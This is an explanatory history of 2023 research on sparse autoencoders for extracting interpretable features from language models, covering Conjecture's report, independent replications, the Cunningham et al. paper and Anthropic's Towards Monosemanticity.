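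Trenton Bricken had shown that autoencoders trained to remove noise from their inputs become sparse. Sharkey and colleagues tried this in place of an L1 penalty on a simpler version of their data, in which all features were equally common and uncorrelated, and the autoencoders also found the true directions. But the noise level had to be set more precisely than the L1 coefficient, and MMCS was usually slightly lower, so the team kept the L1 penalty and did not add noise.

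### Choosing settings without knowing the answer

MMCS against the true features can be computed only for artificial data, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for signs of the right dictionary size and penalty that they could also observe in a real network. They proposed three, so that if one was misleading on real activations, the others might reveal the error.

Dead features were the simplest sign. When an autoencoder has more hidden units than there are features, the L1 penalty tends to switch the extra units off. The researchers counted a unit as dead if it had stayed at zero for the last 500 training batches, or 128,000 artificial activations. Dead units almost never appeared in dictionaries of the true size or smaller. Among the dictionaries with no dead units, the largest one with the strongest penalty had the true size and an α of 0.177, well inside the good range. In principle, then,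 one could increase the dictionary size and the penalty until units began to die.

They also looked for plateaus in the loss. As α rises, the reconstruction error stays almost level for a while and then jumps. The L1 term also has a level stretch, before it falls to zero because no units activate. Where the two stretches coincided, MMCS was high. This gave a way to choose the penalty for a dictionary of known size, but was less helpful for choosing the size. The researchers put the two parts of the loss on a common scale and added them, but found the combined plot hard to interpret even for artificial data. After a commenter questioned the combined plot, they agreed that looking at the two parts separately would probably be better.

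The last method compared dictionaries with one another. There are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong and only one way for it to be right, so two dictionaries that have both found the true features should agree. To apply this, the researchers computed the MMCS between each dictionary and all the larger ones. They expected four cases:

| Sizes of the two dictionaries | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
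| Both right | As high as possible, since both contain the true features |
| One too small, one right | Lower, since the small one merges features or omits some |
| One right, one too large | Nearly as high as possible, since the extra directions are ignored |
| Both too large | High, but reduced by dead units that match nothing |

Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, and Sharkey and colleagues reported that it did. But they acknowledged that a dictionary that is too small might learn only the most common true features instead of merging several into one. Each of its directions would then have an exact match in the larger dictionary, so agreement would be high at the wrong size. One reader who later wrote an explanation of the report thought this had happened, because agreement in the published plot seemed to be highest for a dictionary half the true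 size.

### The six-layer language model

The main test used a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, which the researchers had trained on Wikipedia text. Its residual stream had 256 dimensions and each MLP layer had 1,024 neurons. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on the MLP activations, with up to 102,400 hidden units, and focused on the second layer because the others looked similar.

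None of the three signs behaved as it had on the artificial data. No units died, even in the largest dictionaries. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 hidden units, the number of neurons in the layer, and was fairly flat around 32,000, but had no clear peaks. The agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would score at most about 0.14, so the dictionaries overlapped somewhat, but most of what one autoencoder learned was absent from the others.

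The lack of dead units suggested that even 102,400 directions were too few, which would mean that the layer used more than 100 features per neuron, or more than 400 per dimension of the residual stream. Sharkey and colleagues considered this possible, partly because the model's vocabulary alone had 50,304 tokens, but they told readers to take the plot "with a very heavy pinch of salt".

The low agreement was a good reason for caution. If there were 100,000 real features, two large dictionaries would each find only some of them, but both should still find the common ones. Undertraining is a simpler explanation for both results, because units that start out active take time to die, and two autoencoders with different random starting weights take time to converge on the same directions. The researchers had collected about 15 million activations, roughly 150 for each direction in the largest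 dictionary. Bricken and colleagues later used more than 500 times as many activations. In his retrospective, Sharkey wrote that he strongly suspected undertraining, a problem the team had taken up in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* in April 2023.

The report listed several other possible causes:

- A real feature might be spread over a range of directions instead of having a single one.
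- The activations might contain noise that no dictionary can represent.
- MLP activations are mostly positive, while the artificial ones could have either sign.
- The artificial data might have had too little superposition, or the wrong pattern of common and rare features.

Each of these suggests changing the artificial data until the method fails on it in the same way as on the language model. The researchers planned to do this next. A commenter proposed the opposite control, running the method on data with very few features, such as a dozen clusters of points, to see whether it still reported many. That would have tested the claim about 100,000 features more directly. The researchers said they would be curious to see the results but had not run the test.

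The interim report also doesn't describe what any of the language model's features responded to. The three signs concern dictionary size and penalty strength, and wouldn't show whether a direction corresponds to Arabic script, a part of speech or nothing recognisable. The report therefore provides good evidence that sparse autoencoders can undo superposition when the data fit the assumptions, but almost no evidence that a language model's activations fit them.

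### Doubts about the cost

The figure of 100,000 features also affected the researchers' view of whether to continue. An MLP layer in their model has about half a million weights. An autoencoder with 102,400 hidden units for that layer has about 210 million, 400 times as many as the layer and nearly seven times as many as the entire language model. Each layer would need its own autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that if large models had a similar number of features per dimension, extracting them might take more compute than training the models.

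They thought the scientific problems were manageable and that sparse autoencoders would probably identify the features of small models, if those features existed. They had doubts about the method's use for safety, because a method that worked only on small models would be little help in understanding the most capable ones, and because they wanted to examine models often during training, which would multiply the expense. They found it "increasingly attractive" to build models without superposition, the first of the strategies Elhage and colleagues had listed. They expected the work on sparse coding to be useful even for that approach, since a model without superposition would probably be very sparse.

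This forecast depended on the weakest measurement in the report. Sharkey later regretted giving a specific number, because many readers had taken it too seriously despite the warnings around it. He thought it might have been better to leave out the language model results. That would have prevented the misunderstanding, but also hidden that the method had so far failed on real activations.

### The dispute over publishing early

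The researchers published their work unfinished because they wanted early criticism and wanted others to start extracting features as soon as possible. Conjecture generally released small, frequent updates on its research at the time. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the company in London in late 2021, and it had raised about $10 million from investors.

In June 2023, anonymous critics attacked this practice in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum. They judged most of Conjecture's public research to be low quality and thought that all of it combined would fall short of a workshop paper. In their view, its posts left assumptions unstated, selected favorable evidence and made isolated observations that nobody tested further. They argued that publishing so much work of this kind made good work harder to find and lowered the field's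 standards.

Conjecture's leaders called the post a "hit piece" but agreed that their research output had been weak, as they had already written. A commenter with no stake in the company defended it more fully, arguing that it made little sense to judge its projects by conference-paper standards and that publishing early let others find mistakes sooner. The projects lasted about two weeks each, were meant to find a promising direction, and had been labelled preliminary. The commenter also knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's work on sparse coding and on the structure of weight matrices. The commenter still did not find the company's output very impressive overall, and ranked these projects below *Toy Models of Superposition* in influence.

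The critics replied that an organisation that bets on rare successes must also take its failures into account, and that $10 million and about twenty staff were a lot to use before showing results. They later added a sentence to their post acknowledging that some researchers had found Conjecture's preliminary findings useful.

The critics mentioned the sparse autoencoder report only in passing and objected in detail to other posts, so their judgement of Conjecture as a whole is weak evidence about the report. Some of their criticism does apply, since the report gave little justification for its artificial data, as its researchers admitted when commenters asked, and a reader could not have reproduced the loss from the original description. But the charge of selecting favorable evidence doesn't apply, because the researchers published the plots for every layer of the language model, and these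 contradicted their results on artificial data.

In his retrospective, Sharkey, who had left Conjecture after it turned to other research, defended the policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results that optimize for impact rather than rigour". He thought the policy was partly vindicated because the project he supervised and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had since used sparse autoencoders, or a slight modification of them, on language models. He also thought that critics in mid-2023 could not yet have seen this benefit, which he estimated at between 0.1 and 4 months of progress. His argument is stronger for his own project than for Anthropic's, since an Anthropic researcher had commented under the original report that a team there was already working on very similar things.

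The mistake in the L1 penalty gives some support to both early publication and a slower process. Early publication worked as intended when Steiner found the cause of the strange pattern from the plots alone. But the researchers explained the division away instead of removing it, and the problem carried over into other people's work. A slower process might have exposed the mistake, though nothing suggests that the researchers doubted the division before someone asked about it.

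Sharkey also listed weaknesses that more careful work on the same method would not have fixed. Sparse autoencoders find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, and these may not be the directions the network uses. He thought the autoencoders probably divide features too finely. They also do not explain how features interact, and the L1 penalty shrinks feature activations.

The lack of code was a more practical drawback of the quick release. Sharkey and colleagues had left it out to save time and planned to include it in any final report, but it remained Conjecture's property. In June 2023, outsiders repeated the toy-model experiments in *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* and released their own code so that others could test and extend the method.

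## January to September 2023: independent replications and the Cunningham paper

In January and February 2023, after their interim report, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained a much smaller language model and ran autoencoders on the 64 neurons of its third MLP layer. The model still had six layers, but its residual stream had 16 dimensions instead of 256. They also made their artificial data harder by raising the number of features per dimension from two to eight, which partly addressed one of the commenters' objections. They reported this change in *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides released in April.

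The language model results now looked much more like those on artificial data, and the researchers suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch. They estimated, very tentatively, that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron.

This time Sharkey and colleagues also looked at what the features responded to, and listed a random sample of 31 with short labels. Feature 591 responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", feature 324 to commas after numbers, and feature 570 to the 9 in years like 19xx. They marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, and one as possibly dead. A few others had labels that combined things with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". They estimated from a labelled subset that about 600 features would be easy to label.

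If that estimate is right, a layer of 64 neurons had more than nine readable features per neuron, as superposition predicts. But the researchers wrote the labels after looking at the text that activated each feature most, and they had not checked whether single neurons or random directions would look just as readable. They listed that comparison as a next step, along with larger models, automated labelling, and editing a model through its features. Other people did most of this work over the following months.

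### Replications with open code

In June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, rebuilt Conjecture's toy-model experiments from outside the company. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had made their own replications.

About two weeks later, Cunningham and Riggs moved on to a language model in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. They used nanoGPT, a compact open-source program by Andrej Karpathy, to train a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP layer. Training took about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. They then trained autoencoders of different sizes on the second layer and compared the dictionaries.

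As in the interim report, the average similarity between dictionaries fell as the dictionaries grew. Cunningham and Riggs plotted each feature's similarity separately, as commenters on the interim report had requested, and found two distinct groups. Features in one group had nearly exact matches in the larger dictionary, while those in the other had similarities of about 0.25 to 0.4, roughly what random directions would produce.

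As dictionary size increased, the number of well-matched features rose well beyond the number of dimensions, but the number of unmatched features rose faster and lowered the average. The dictionaries in the interim report could also have contained a similar group of exact matches despite their low averages.

In the replication, longer training raised the average similarity only slowly, so Cunningham and Riggs could not tell whether the dictionaries would ever fully converge. The number of features with a match above 0.9 rose more clearly.

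Contrary to their expectations, Cunningham and Riggs found that the learned features were spread over the layer's neurons at least as evenly as random directions. They calculated that the effective number of neurons used per direction was about 85 for the well-matched features, 83 for the others and 82 for random directions. In some models of superposition, by contrast, each feature uses only a few neurons, so that the neurons' nonlinearity can filter out interference.

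The text that activated the well-matched features most strongly often had a clear theme. Cunningham and Riggs warned that they could not say anything significant until they had compared the features with neurons and with other decompositions.

### Features in Pythia-70M

In July, Riggs applied the method to Pythia-70M, a model he had not trained himself. It is one of the smallest in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. It has six layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons per MLP layer.

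Riggs trained two dictionaries on the MLP neurons of layer 2 and treated a feature as real if both contained it. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, he reported more than 600 such features and guessed that 8,000 to 16,000 were learnable. He checked by hand only the 70 features that were most similar across the two dictionaries, at about two minutes each, so the count of 600 assumes that similar features are meaningful. The layer also has more than 600 neurons, so the count is not direct evidence that it has more features than neurons.

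He studied one feature in detail. Feature 52 activated on dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and not on the ones that close it. Riggs tested this explanation in several ways:

- He removed one word at a time from the text. Without the final dollar sign, the activation at the end of one passage fell from 5 to 0.
- He subtracted the feature from the model's activations. The predictions changed only for tokens connected with LaTeX, some for the better and some for the worse.
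- He sampled text from the whole range of activations instead of only the top. Nearly all of it was LaTeX, but "$ 100 billion tariff" produced a weak activation of 0.14.
- He put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of "for all $". The tokens that lowered the activation were mostly about money, and there were only 97 of them.

He also asked whether the autoencoder had merely found a neuron that was already monosemantic. The feature involved between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on the threshold. In another dictionary, which had learned to copy the neurons, most directions involved only one neuron.

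Riggs also looked for the output tokens that the feature's direction would favor, and for the tokens whose predictions changed most when he removed it, but neither list made sense. Most of the features without a match in the second dictionary were dead or nearly dead, but after training on more data he found unmatched features that seemed meaningful. A feature may therefore lack a match only because one of the dictionaries didn't learn it.

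The residual stream gave clearer results. In *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, also from July, Riggs reported more than 3,000 features. The dictionary behind his examples had only about 2,000 directions, so it cannot have produced all of them, but he had also trained one twice that size.

Most of the residual stream features stood for a single word or for closely related tokens, such as "not" and "'t". Others seemed to stand for German text, last names, or the question-and-answer format of the website Stack Exchange. Removing a feature now had the effect its label would suggest. Without the feature for titles with capitalised words, the log-probability of " Of" in a title fell by 4, making the word about 55 times less likely.

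One commenter was most impressed by a feature for the second word in phrases of the form "[word] and [word]", because the model cannot compute it from the current token alone. Another commenter suggested a simpler label, "the previous token is 'and'". Riggs mostly agreed, though removing the word before "and" sometimes changed the feature's activation too. He had published quickly because the results looked strong, and had not yet compared them with any baseline.

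### Scoring explanations automatically

Interpreting thousands of features by hand at two minutes each is too slow, and a researcher who hopes to find meaning may judge them too generously. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 2023) had introduced an automated alternative. The method was designed for the neurons of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, but it works for anything that assigns a number to each token. OpenAI released the code and explanations for all 307,200 of GPT-2's neurons.

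Cunningham used this protocol in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, his July post on Pythia-70M. His version had the following steps:

1. Take one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and record how strongly the feature activates on each token.
2. Choose the 20 fragments with the highest activation. Show five of them, with the activations, to GPT-4, and ask it to explain when the feature activates.
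3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five of them strongly activating and five random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the feature's automated interpretability score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and a score near 0 means that the explanation is useless for prediction. One feature, explained as detecting dollar signs in financial data, scored 0.38. It also responded to pound and euro signs, so a slightly broader explanation would probably have scored higher. A good feature can therefore get a low score because its explanation is bad.

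Features learned from the MLP neurons of layer 1 scored higher on interpretability than single neurons, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) or independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions whose values are as far from a normal distribution as possible. Only about the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable.

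Cunningham then checked whether the comparison was fair, since autoencoder features activate only above a learned threshold that filters out weak interference, and bare directions have no threshold. The learned features still did better without the threshold, and adding one to random directions did not noticeably improve their results. When tested only on random fragments, however, the learned features were almost useless without their threshold.

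On the residual stream, the learned features had no advantage over the 512 individual coordinates. Cunningham traced this to the mixture of fragments in the third step. For example, a coordinate might have activations of 8, 6, 9 and 7 on four tokens of a text full of numbers, and 1, 0, 1 and 0 on four tokens of an ordinary text. The explanation "numeric text" gives predictions of 8 on every token of the first text and 0 on every token of the second. The correlation between predictions and activations is 0.97, although the explanation does not account for any of the variation within either text. Several coordinates of Pythia's residual stream behaved like this.

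When he scored strongly activating and random fragments separately, the learned features beat every baseline on both. He had a sound reason to separate the scores, but he did so only after the standard score had shown no difference, so the result is weaker evidence than a clear result on the standard score would have been.

In September, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found further problems with the protocol. A neuron that detects the concept in its explanation should activate on all text about that concept and on no other text, and changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing those neurons had little or no such effect. Some of the errors may have arisen because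 a neuron responded to several unrelated things, which no short description can capture accurately.

EleutherAI later pointed out that the scoring method penalizes overly broad explanations less than overly narrow ones. If a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" covers every case where the feature activates, but also many where it doesn't.

These weaknesses make a single score hard to interpret. They matter less when researchers use the same procedure to compare two sets of directions, unless the procedure favors one kind of direction, as the mixed fragments did.

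### The Cunningham paper

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues combined and extended the group's results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained dictionaries on every layer of Pythia-70M and on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions.

The paper had five authors. Cunningham worked through EleutherAI and MATS, a programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Aidan Ewart worked through EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and Riggs through EleutherAI. Lee Sharkey was by then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Robert Huben, who listed no affiliation, had written *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition"*, a guide to the interim report, in June. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, provided computing power through EleutherAI, and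 OpenAI gave credits for using its models.

The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024 with its authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). By May of that year, Cunningham had also co-authored Anthropic's large follow-up study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024).

The group ran the open Pythia models on text from the Pile, a large public collection, to produce activations, and scored the features using OpenAI's published protocol. They also released their own code.

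### Shared weights

In the autoencoder described at the start, the encoder weights W can differ from the dictionary directions D. Cunningham and colleagues made them the same and left out the offset that centres the data:

f = ReLU(Dᵀx + b)

x̂ = Df

Dᵀ is the transpose of the dictionary, so each direction is also the row of weights that detects it. The loss was the squared error plus α times the sum of the activations, without the division by dictionary size that had complicated the interim report.

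Cunningham et al. gave three reasons for sharing weights between the encoder and decoder. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it. Sharing also halves the memory that the autoencoder needs, and it leaves only one direction to call the feature.

Shared weights have a disadvantage when features overlap. Suppose two features in a plane have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), with a dot product of 0.5. If only the first is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Shared weights give strengths of 2 and 1, so the second feature wrongly appears to be present. Adding an offset of −1 to both corrects the second strength to 0 but also lowers the first to 1. Separate encoder weights of (1, −0.577) and (0, 1.155) give the correct strengths, 2 and 0, and are also correct when both features are active.

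Sharing the weights did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but it sometimes did on MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who worked on an MLP layer, kept the two sets separate.

### Scores against the baselines

For the main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each residual stream layer of Pythia-70M. Their dictionaries had 1,024 directions, twice the number of dimensions. To show what typical features looked like, they published the first five from layer 1 in the dictionary's arbitrary order:

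| GPT-4's explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activation for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

These five average 0.31. Even the best explanation has a correlation of only 0.57, which means it accounts for about a third of the variation in its feature's activations, and that feature responds to both a number and names. "Highly interpretable" in the paper's title is therefore best understood as a comparison with the alternatives.

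In the early layers, the learned features scored far above individual coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. This time the advantage appeared on the standard mixture of fragments, where there had been none in the July experiment. The advantage shrank in later layers, and by layer 4 the learned features scored about the same as ICA. In layer 5, the last layer, they scored barely higher than the baselines.

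The researchers tested two ways the comparison might have favored their method. First, they scored every set of directions on random fragments only. All the scores fell, but the learned features stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. Second, they gave PCA and ICA an equivalent of the autoencoder's threshold by allowing only as many directions to be active at once as the autoencoder used on average. The lack of a threshold explained at most a small part of the difference. ICA was still at a disadvantage because it ran so slowly that the team could give it only about 4 million activations.

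ICA may have done well among the baselines because it looks for directions whose values are far from normally distributed, and these are more likely to be features. A real feature is usually zero and occasionally large, while interference from many small overlaps adds up to something close to a normal distribution. Across the learned features, though, the correlation between the shape of the distribution and the interpretability score was only about 0.2.

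Dictionary size had little effect on interpretability scores. Dictionaries with fewer directions than the activations have dimensions produced features about as interpretable as those from overcomplete dictionaries, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. High scores therefore support sparse coding as a way to find readable directions, but they are weak evidence of how many features the model has. A better argument about the number of features is that larger dictionaries kept finding features of similar quality that explained more of the activation.

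### Removing and patching features

A readable direction may still have no role in the model's computation, so Cunningham and colleagues tested whether changing features changed what Pythia-410M did.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to make a language model forget gender. They prompted it with sentences of the form "My name is … and my gender is …" and removed one feature at a time by deleting the activation's component along that feature's direction. They compared this with two established methods. The first deletes the direction between the average activations for male and female names. The second, LEACE, removes a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it.

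In early layers, erasing a single feature reduced the model's ability to predict gender more than either method did, while changing its other predictions less. Erasing the best features often also worked on a second task, predicting "he" or "she" after a name, where the other methods failed. However, the researchers chose these features from a dictionary of 4,096 by ranking them on how well erasing each one hid gender from a classifier, then testing the top four on 32 examples. This selection relied on human labels, although the dictionary was learned without them. The abstract of the conference version drops the erasure result and reports the next experiment instead.

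That experiment used a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Researchers also run a corrupted version of the prompt, with the names changed so that the correct answer is different. They then copy parts of the original activation into the corrupted run to find which parts are enough to restore the original behaviour, a method called activation patching.

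Earlier work had mostly patched whole components of a model. Cunningham and colleagues patched individual features in layer 12:

x′ = x̄ + (f₁ − f̄₁)d₁ + (f₂ − f̄₂)d₂ + …

Here x̄ is the activation on the corrupted prompt, f̄ is a feature's strength there, and f is its strength on the original prompt. The sum covers only the features the researchers choose to patch. If a feature has strength 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, patching it adds 2 times its direction to x̄.

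To choose the features, they adapted ACDC, an automated method for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task. Their version removes features from the patch one at a time and restores a feature only if removing it reduces performance by more than a threshold. They evaluated performance by KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from its original ones. Raising the threshold leaves fewer features but makes the result less faithful.

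Very few features recovered most of the behaviour that the dictionary could recover. Dictionaries trained with a stronger sparsity penalty needed fewer features. Patching with the learned features was more precise than patching with principal components.

But even patching every feature did not fully restore the original predictions. Write the original activation as its reconstruction plus a remainder, x = x̂ + r, and the corrupted one as the corrupted reconstruction plus a remainder r̄. If all the features are patched, the formula gives

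x′ = x̂ + r̄

The features now have their original strengths, but whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct still comes from the corrupted prompt. A stronger penalty makes this remainder larger, so the dictionaries that isolated the behaviour in the fewest features also left the largest error. PCA leaves no remainder when it uses all its components. The experiment therefore shows that some of the information about the names lies in a few readable directions, and more of it lies in the part the dictionary missed.

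### Apostrophes and closing brackets

The paper's case studies examine single features of Pythia-70M. Feature 556 activated almost only on apostrophes, and its weaker activations were on other punctuation. Removing it lowered the prediction of "s" the most, which is consistent with a feature that helps the model complete possessives and words such as "let's". By comparison, the residual stream coordinate that responded most to apostrophes represented different things at different activation strengths.

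Feature 556 did not activate on every apostrophe. Two other features covered apostrophes, one in forms such as "I'll" and the other in forms such as "don't". This division is reasonable because each form is followed by a different token, but it shows that a dictionary can represent one obvious property as several features. How finely a dictionary divides such properties depends on the researcher's settings as well as on the language model.

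Cunningham and colleagues also traced a feature back through the layers. They started with feature 2027 in layer 5, whose direction most favored tokens containing a closing bracket. They sampled 20 passages on which it activated at least at half its maximum, removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, and ranked those features by how much removing them reduced feature 2027's activation. They then repeated the process for the most important features. This produced a tree of features for situations in which a closing bracket is likely, such as dates and acronyms.

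The tree is incomplete because the method follows only the strongest causes. It does not connect a feature for opening brackets in layer 0 to another in layer 1, although their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Many such features recurred across layers with similar directions, as Yun and colleagues had expected of BERT.

The closing-bracket feature may also explain the low scores in the last layer. The automated protocol shows GPT-4 only the text on which a feature activates, and for this feature those passages have little in common except what comes next. A feature like this is easier to describe by its effect on the output. But one example is not enough to determine how much of the decline is due to the protocol and how much to the dictionaries.

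### Reconstruction error and dead features

When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations of layer 2 with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, averaged geometrically over a text. The typical probability therefore fell from 4 percent to 2.5 percent, a large loss for a change to one layer. They concluded that they had not fully captured what the layer represents.

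Some of the loss may have come from too little training. Cunningham and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 10 to 50 million activations, about as many as Yun and colleagues had used two years earlier and at most 1/160 as many as Anthropic's team used. They noted that larger dictionaries took longer to converge.

They also looked for a natural setting of the sparsity penalty, as Sharkey had at Conjecture. If the activations had one correct decomposition, the error might stay low as the number of active features decreased, then rise sharply below a certain number. Instead, it rose smoothly. The researchers took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

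Training dictionaries on MLP layers remained difficult. On the residual stream, a dictionary could have at least four times as many features as the stream had dimensions before features began to die. On MLP layers, many features died even with no sparsity penalty. In one typical case, a dictionary had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, but fewer than half were active enough to score, so the working part was no longer overcomplete. The surviving features were often more interpretable than neurons, but dead features did not lower the average interpretability score because the protocol skips any feature that activates on too few fragments.

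Cunningham and colleagues attributed the dead features to the MLP's nonlinearity. It leaves much of the space of possible activations empty, so a hidden unit in the autoencoder can easily get stuck where it almost never activates. Giving the encoder and decoder separate weights kept more features alive. The team also planned to reset dead features during training, as Bricken and colleagues did.

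## October 2023: Anthropic's monosemanticity paper and how it compares

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the Cunningham paper. Since publishing *Toy Models of Superposition*, the team had explored all three strategies listed in that paper. They gave up on the first, training models without superposition, because even their sparsest models had polysemantic neurons.

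### One neuron and four features

The example is a language model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. Every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

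Suppose the neuron turns on only for A. When it is on, the model predicts A's token with certainty. When it is off, the model cannot tell B, C and D apart, so it gives each of their tokens a probability of 1/3. The loss is

¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose between:

½ × ln 2 + ½ × ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training favors the neuron that mixes A and B because that neuron gives a lower loss. This happens without superposition, since a single neuron has no overlapping directions.

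The result depends on how common the features are, because a neuron conveys the most information when it is on half the time. If A appeared in more than 40 percent of texts and the other three features shared the rest equally, a neuron reserved for A would give the lower loss. But most features of real text are far rarer. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens in Anthropic's training data, so a neuron reserved for it would almost always be off.

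The choice of loss also matters, because the two neurons in the example tie at 0.5 under squared error. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues did not expect the same problem in the autoencoder's hidden units.

"Towards Monosemanticity" concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic. Its evidence supports a narrower claim, that making neurons fire rarely is not enough to do so.

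### The choice of an autoencoder

The remaining option was to look for a dictionary in a model that had already finished training. Anthropic's researchers first tried this on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series of interpretability research, that this was harder than they had expected and that they eventually switched to language models. Seven of them shared early work in "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning," part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023).

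Anthropic's team tried several classical solvers and found that they overfitted. In a comment on Robert Huben's *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), Aidan Ewart, who had worked on the Cunningham paper, said Anthropic had found that FISTA gave worse dictionaries than an autoencoder, even though FISTA can reach a lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity. Yun and colleagues had used FISTA on BERT.

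Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder because it was fast and because a stronger solver might find features that the model itself cannot access. But in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) discuss later work on the accuracy lost when one encoder handles all inputs, compared with a solver that handles each input separately. They add that better accuracy would not prove that the strengths belong to the intended features. Judging whether a weak encoder is an advantage therefore requires evidence about the features themselves.

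### The language model and its dictionaries

Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer, with an attention block followed by an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The researchers chose such a small model for three reasons. It probably has fewer features than a larger model, so a dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover most of them. It was also small enough to train on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, far more than a model of its size needs, which they hoped would give cleaner features. Finally, its MLP layer affects the output almost linearly, so they could calculate which next tokens each feature makes more or less likely.

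This last advantage also makes the results harder to generalize, because features are more likely to look like simple directions in a model whose later computation is linear. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this and cited the Cunningham group's results on deeper models as a reason to expect the method to generalize.

To train the autoencoders, Anthropic's researchers ran the model on 40 million passages from the Pile, took the MLP activations for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors. Each training run used about 8 billion of them, none more than once. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features.

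Training on more data made the features look sharper to the researchers, but they found no single number that measured how good a dictionary was. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but this did not match their impressions of the features. Instead, they combined several signs: whether the features made sense on inspection, how many were active and how often, how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, and how the method performed on toy models.

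The centring offset c and the way of keeping every dictionary direction at length one both became important in later replications. Without the offset, the method failed on toy data that were not centred on zero. Rescaling each direction to length one after every training step discards part of the update that the optimiser has just made. Before each step, the team therefore removed the part of the gradient that would change a direction's length, which slightly reduced the loss.

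### Restarting dead features

Dead features had been a serious problem for the Cunningham group on MLP layers. Anthropic's team dealt with them by restarting them four times, at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million. Each restart had the following stages:

1. Find every hidden unit that has not been active in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activations.
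3. For each dead unit, draw one of these activations at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with a loss of 3 is therefore nine times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 1.
4. Point the unit's dictionary direction at the chosen activation.
5. Point its encoder weights the same way, but give them only a fifth of the average length among living units, and set its offset b to zero.
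6. Clear the optimiser's memory of past gradients for the changed weights.

The restarted units are set to respond to inputs that the autoencoder handles worst. Their encoder weights are short, so they respond weakly at first and don't disturb the rest of the dictionary. The procedure worked better than leaving dead units alone or giving them new random weights, but the loss still jumped after each restart, and restarting too often made training fail.

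In the main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 features were still dead at the end of training, meaning they were inactive on all of 100 million tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. The researchers considered these an artefact of training and left both groups out of their analysis, which leaves 3,636 features, or about seven per neuron.

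### Arabic script and other test cases

"Towards Monosemanticity" examined four features closely, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The researchers chose these partly because a simple program can recognise such text, so they could check the features against millions of tokens.
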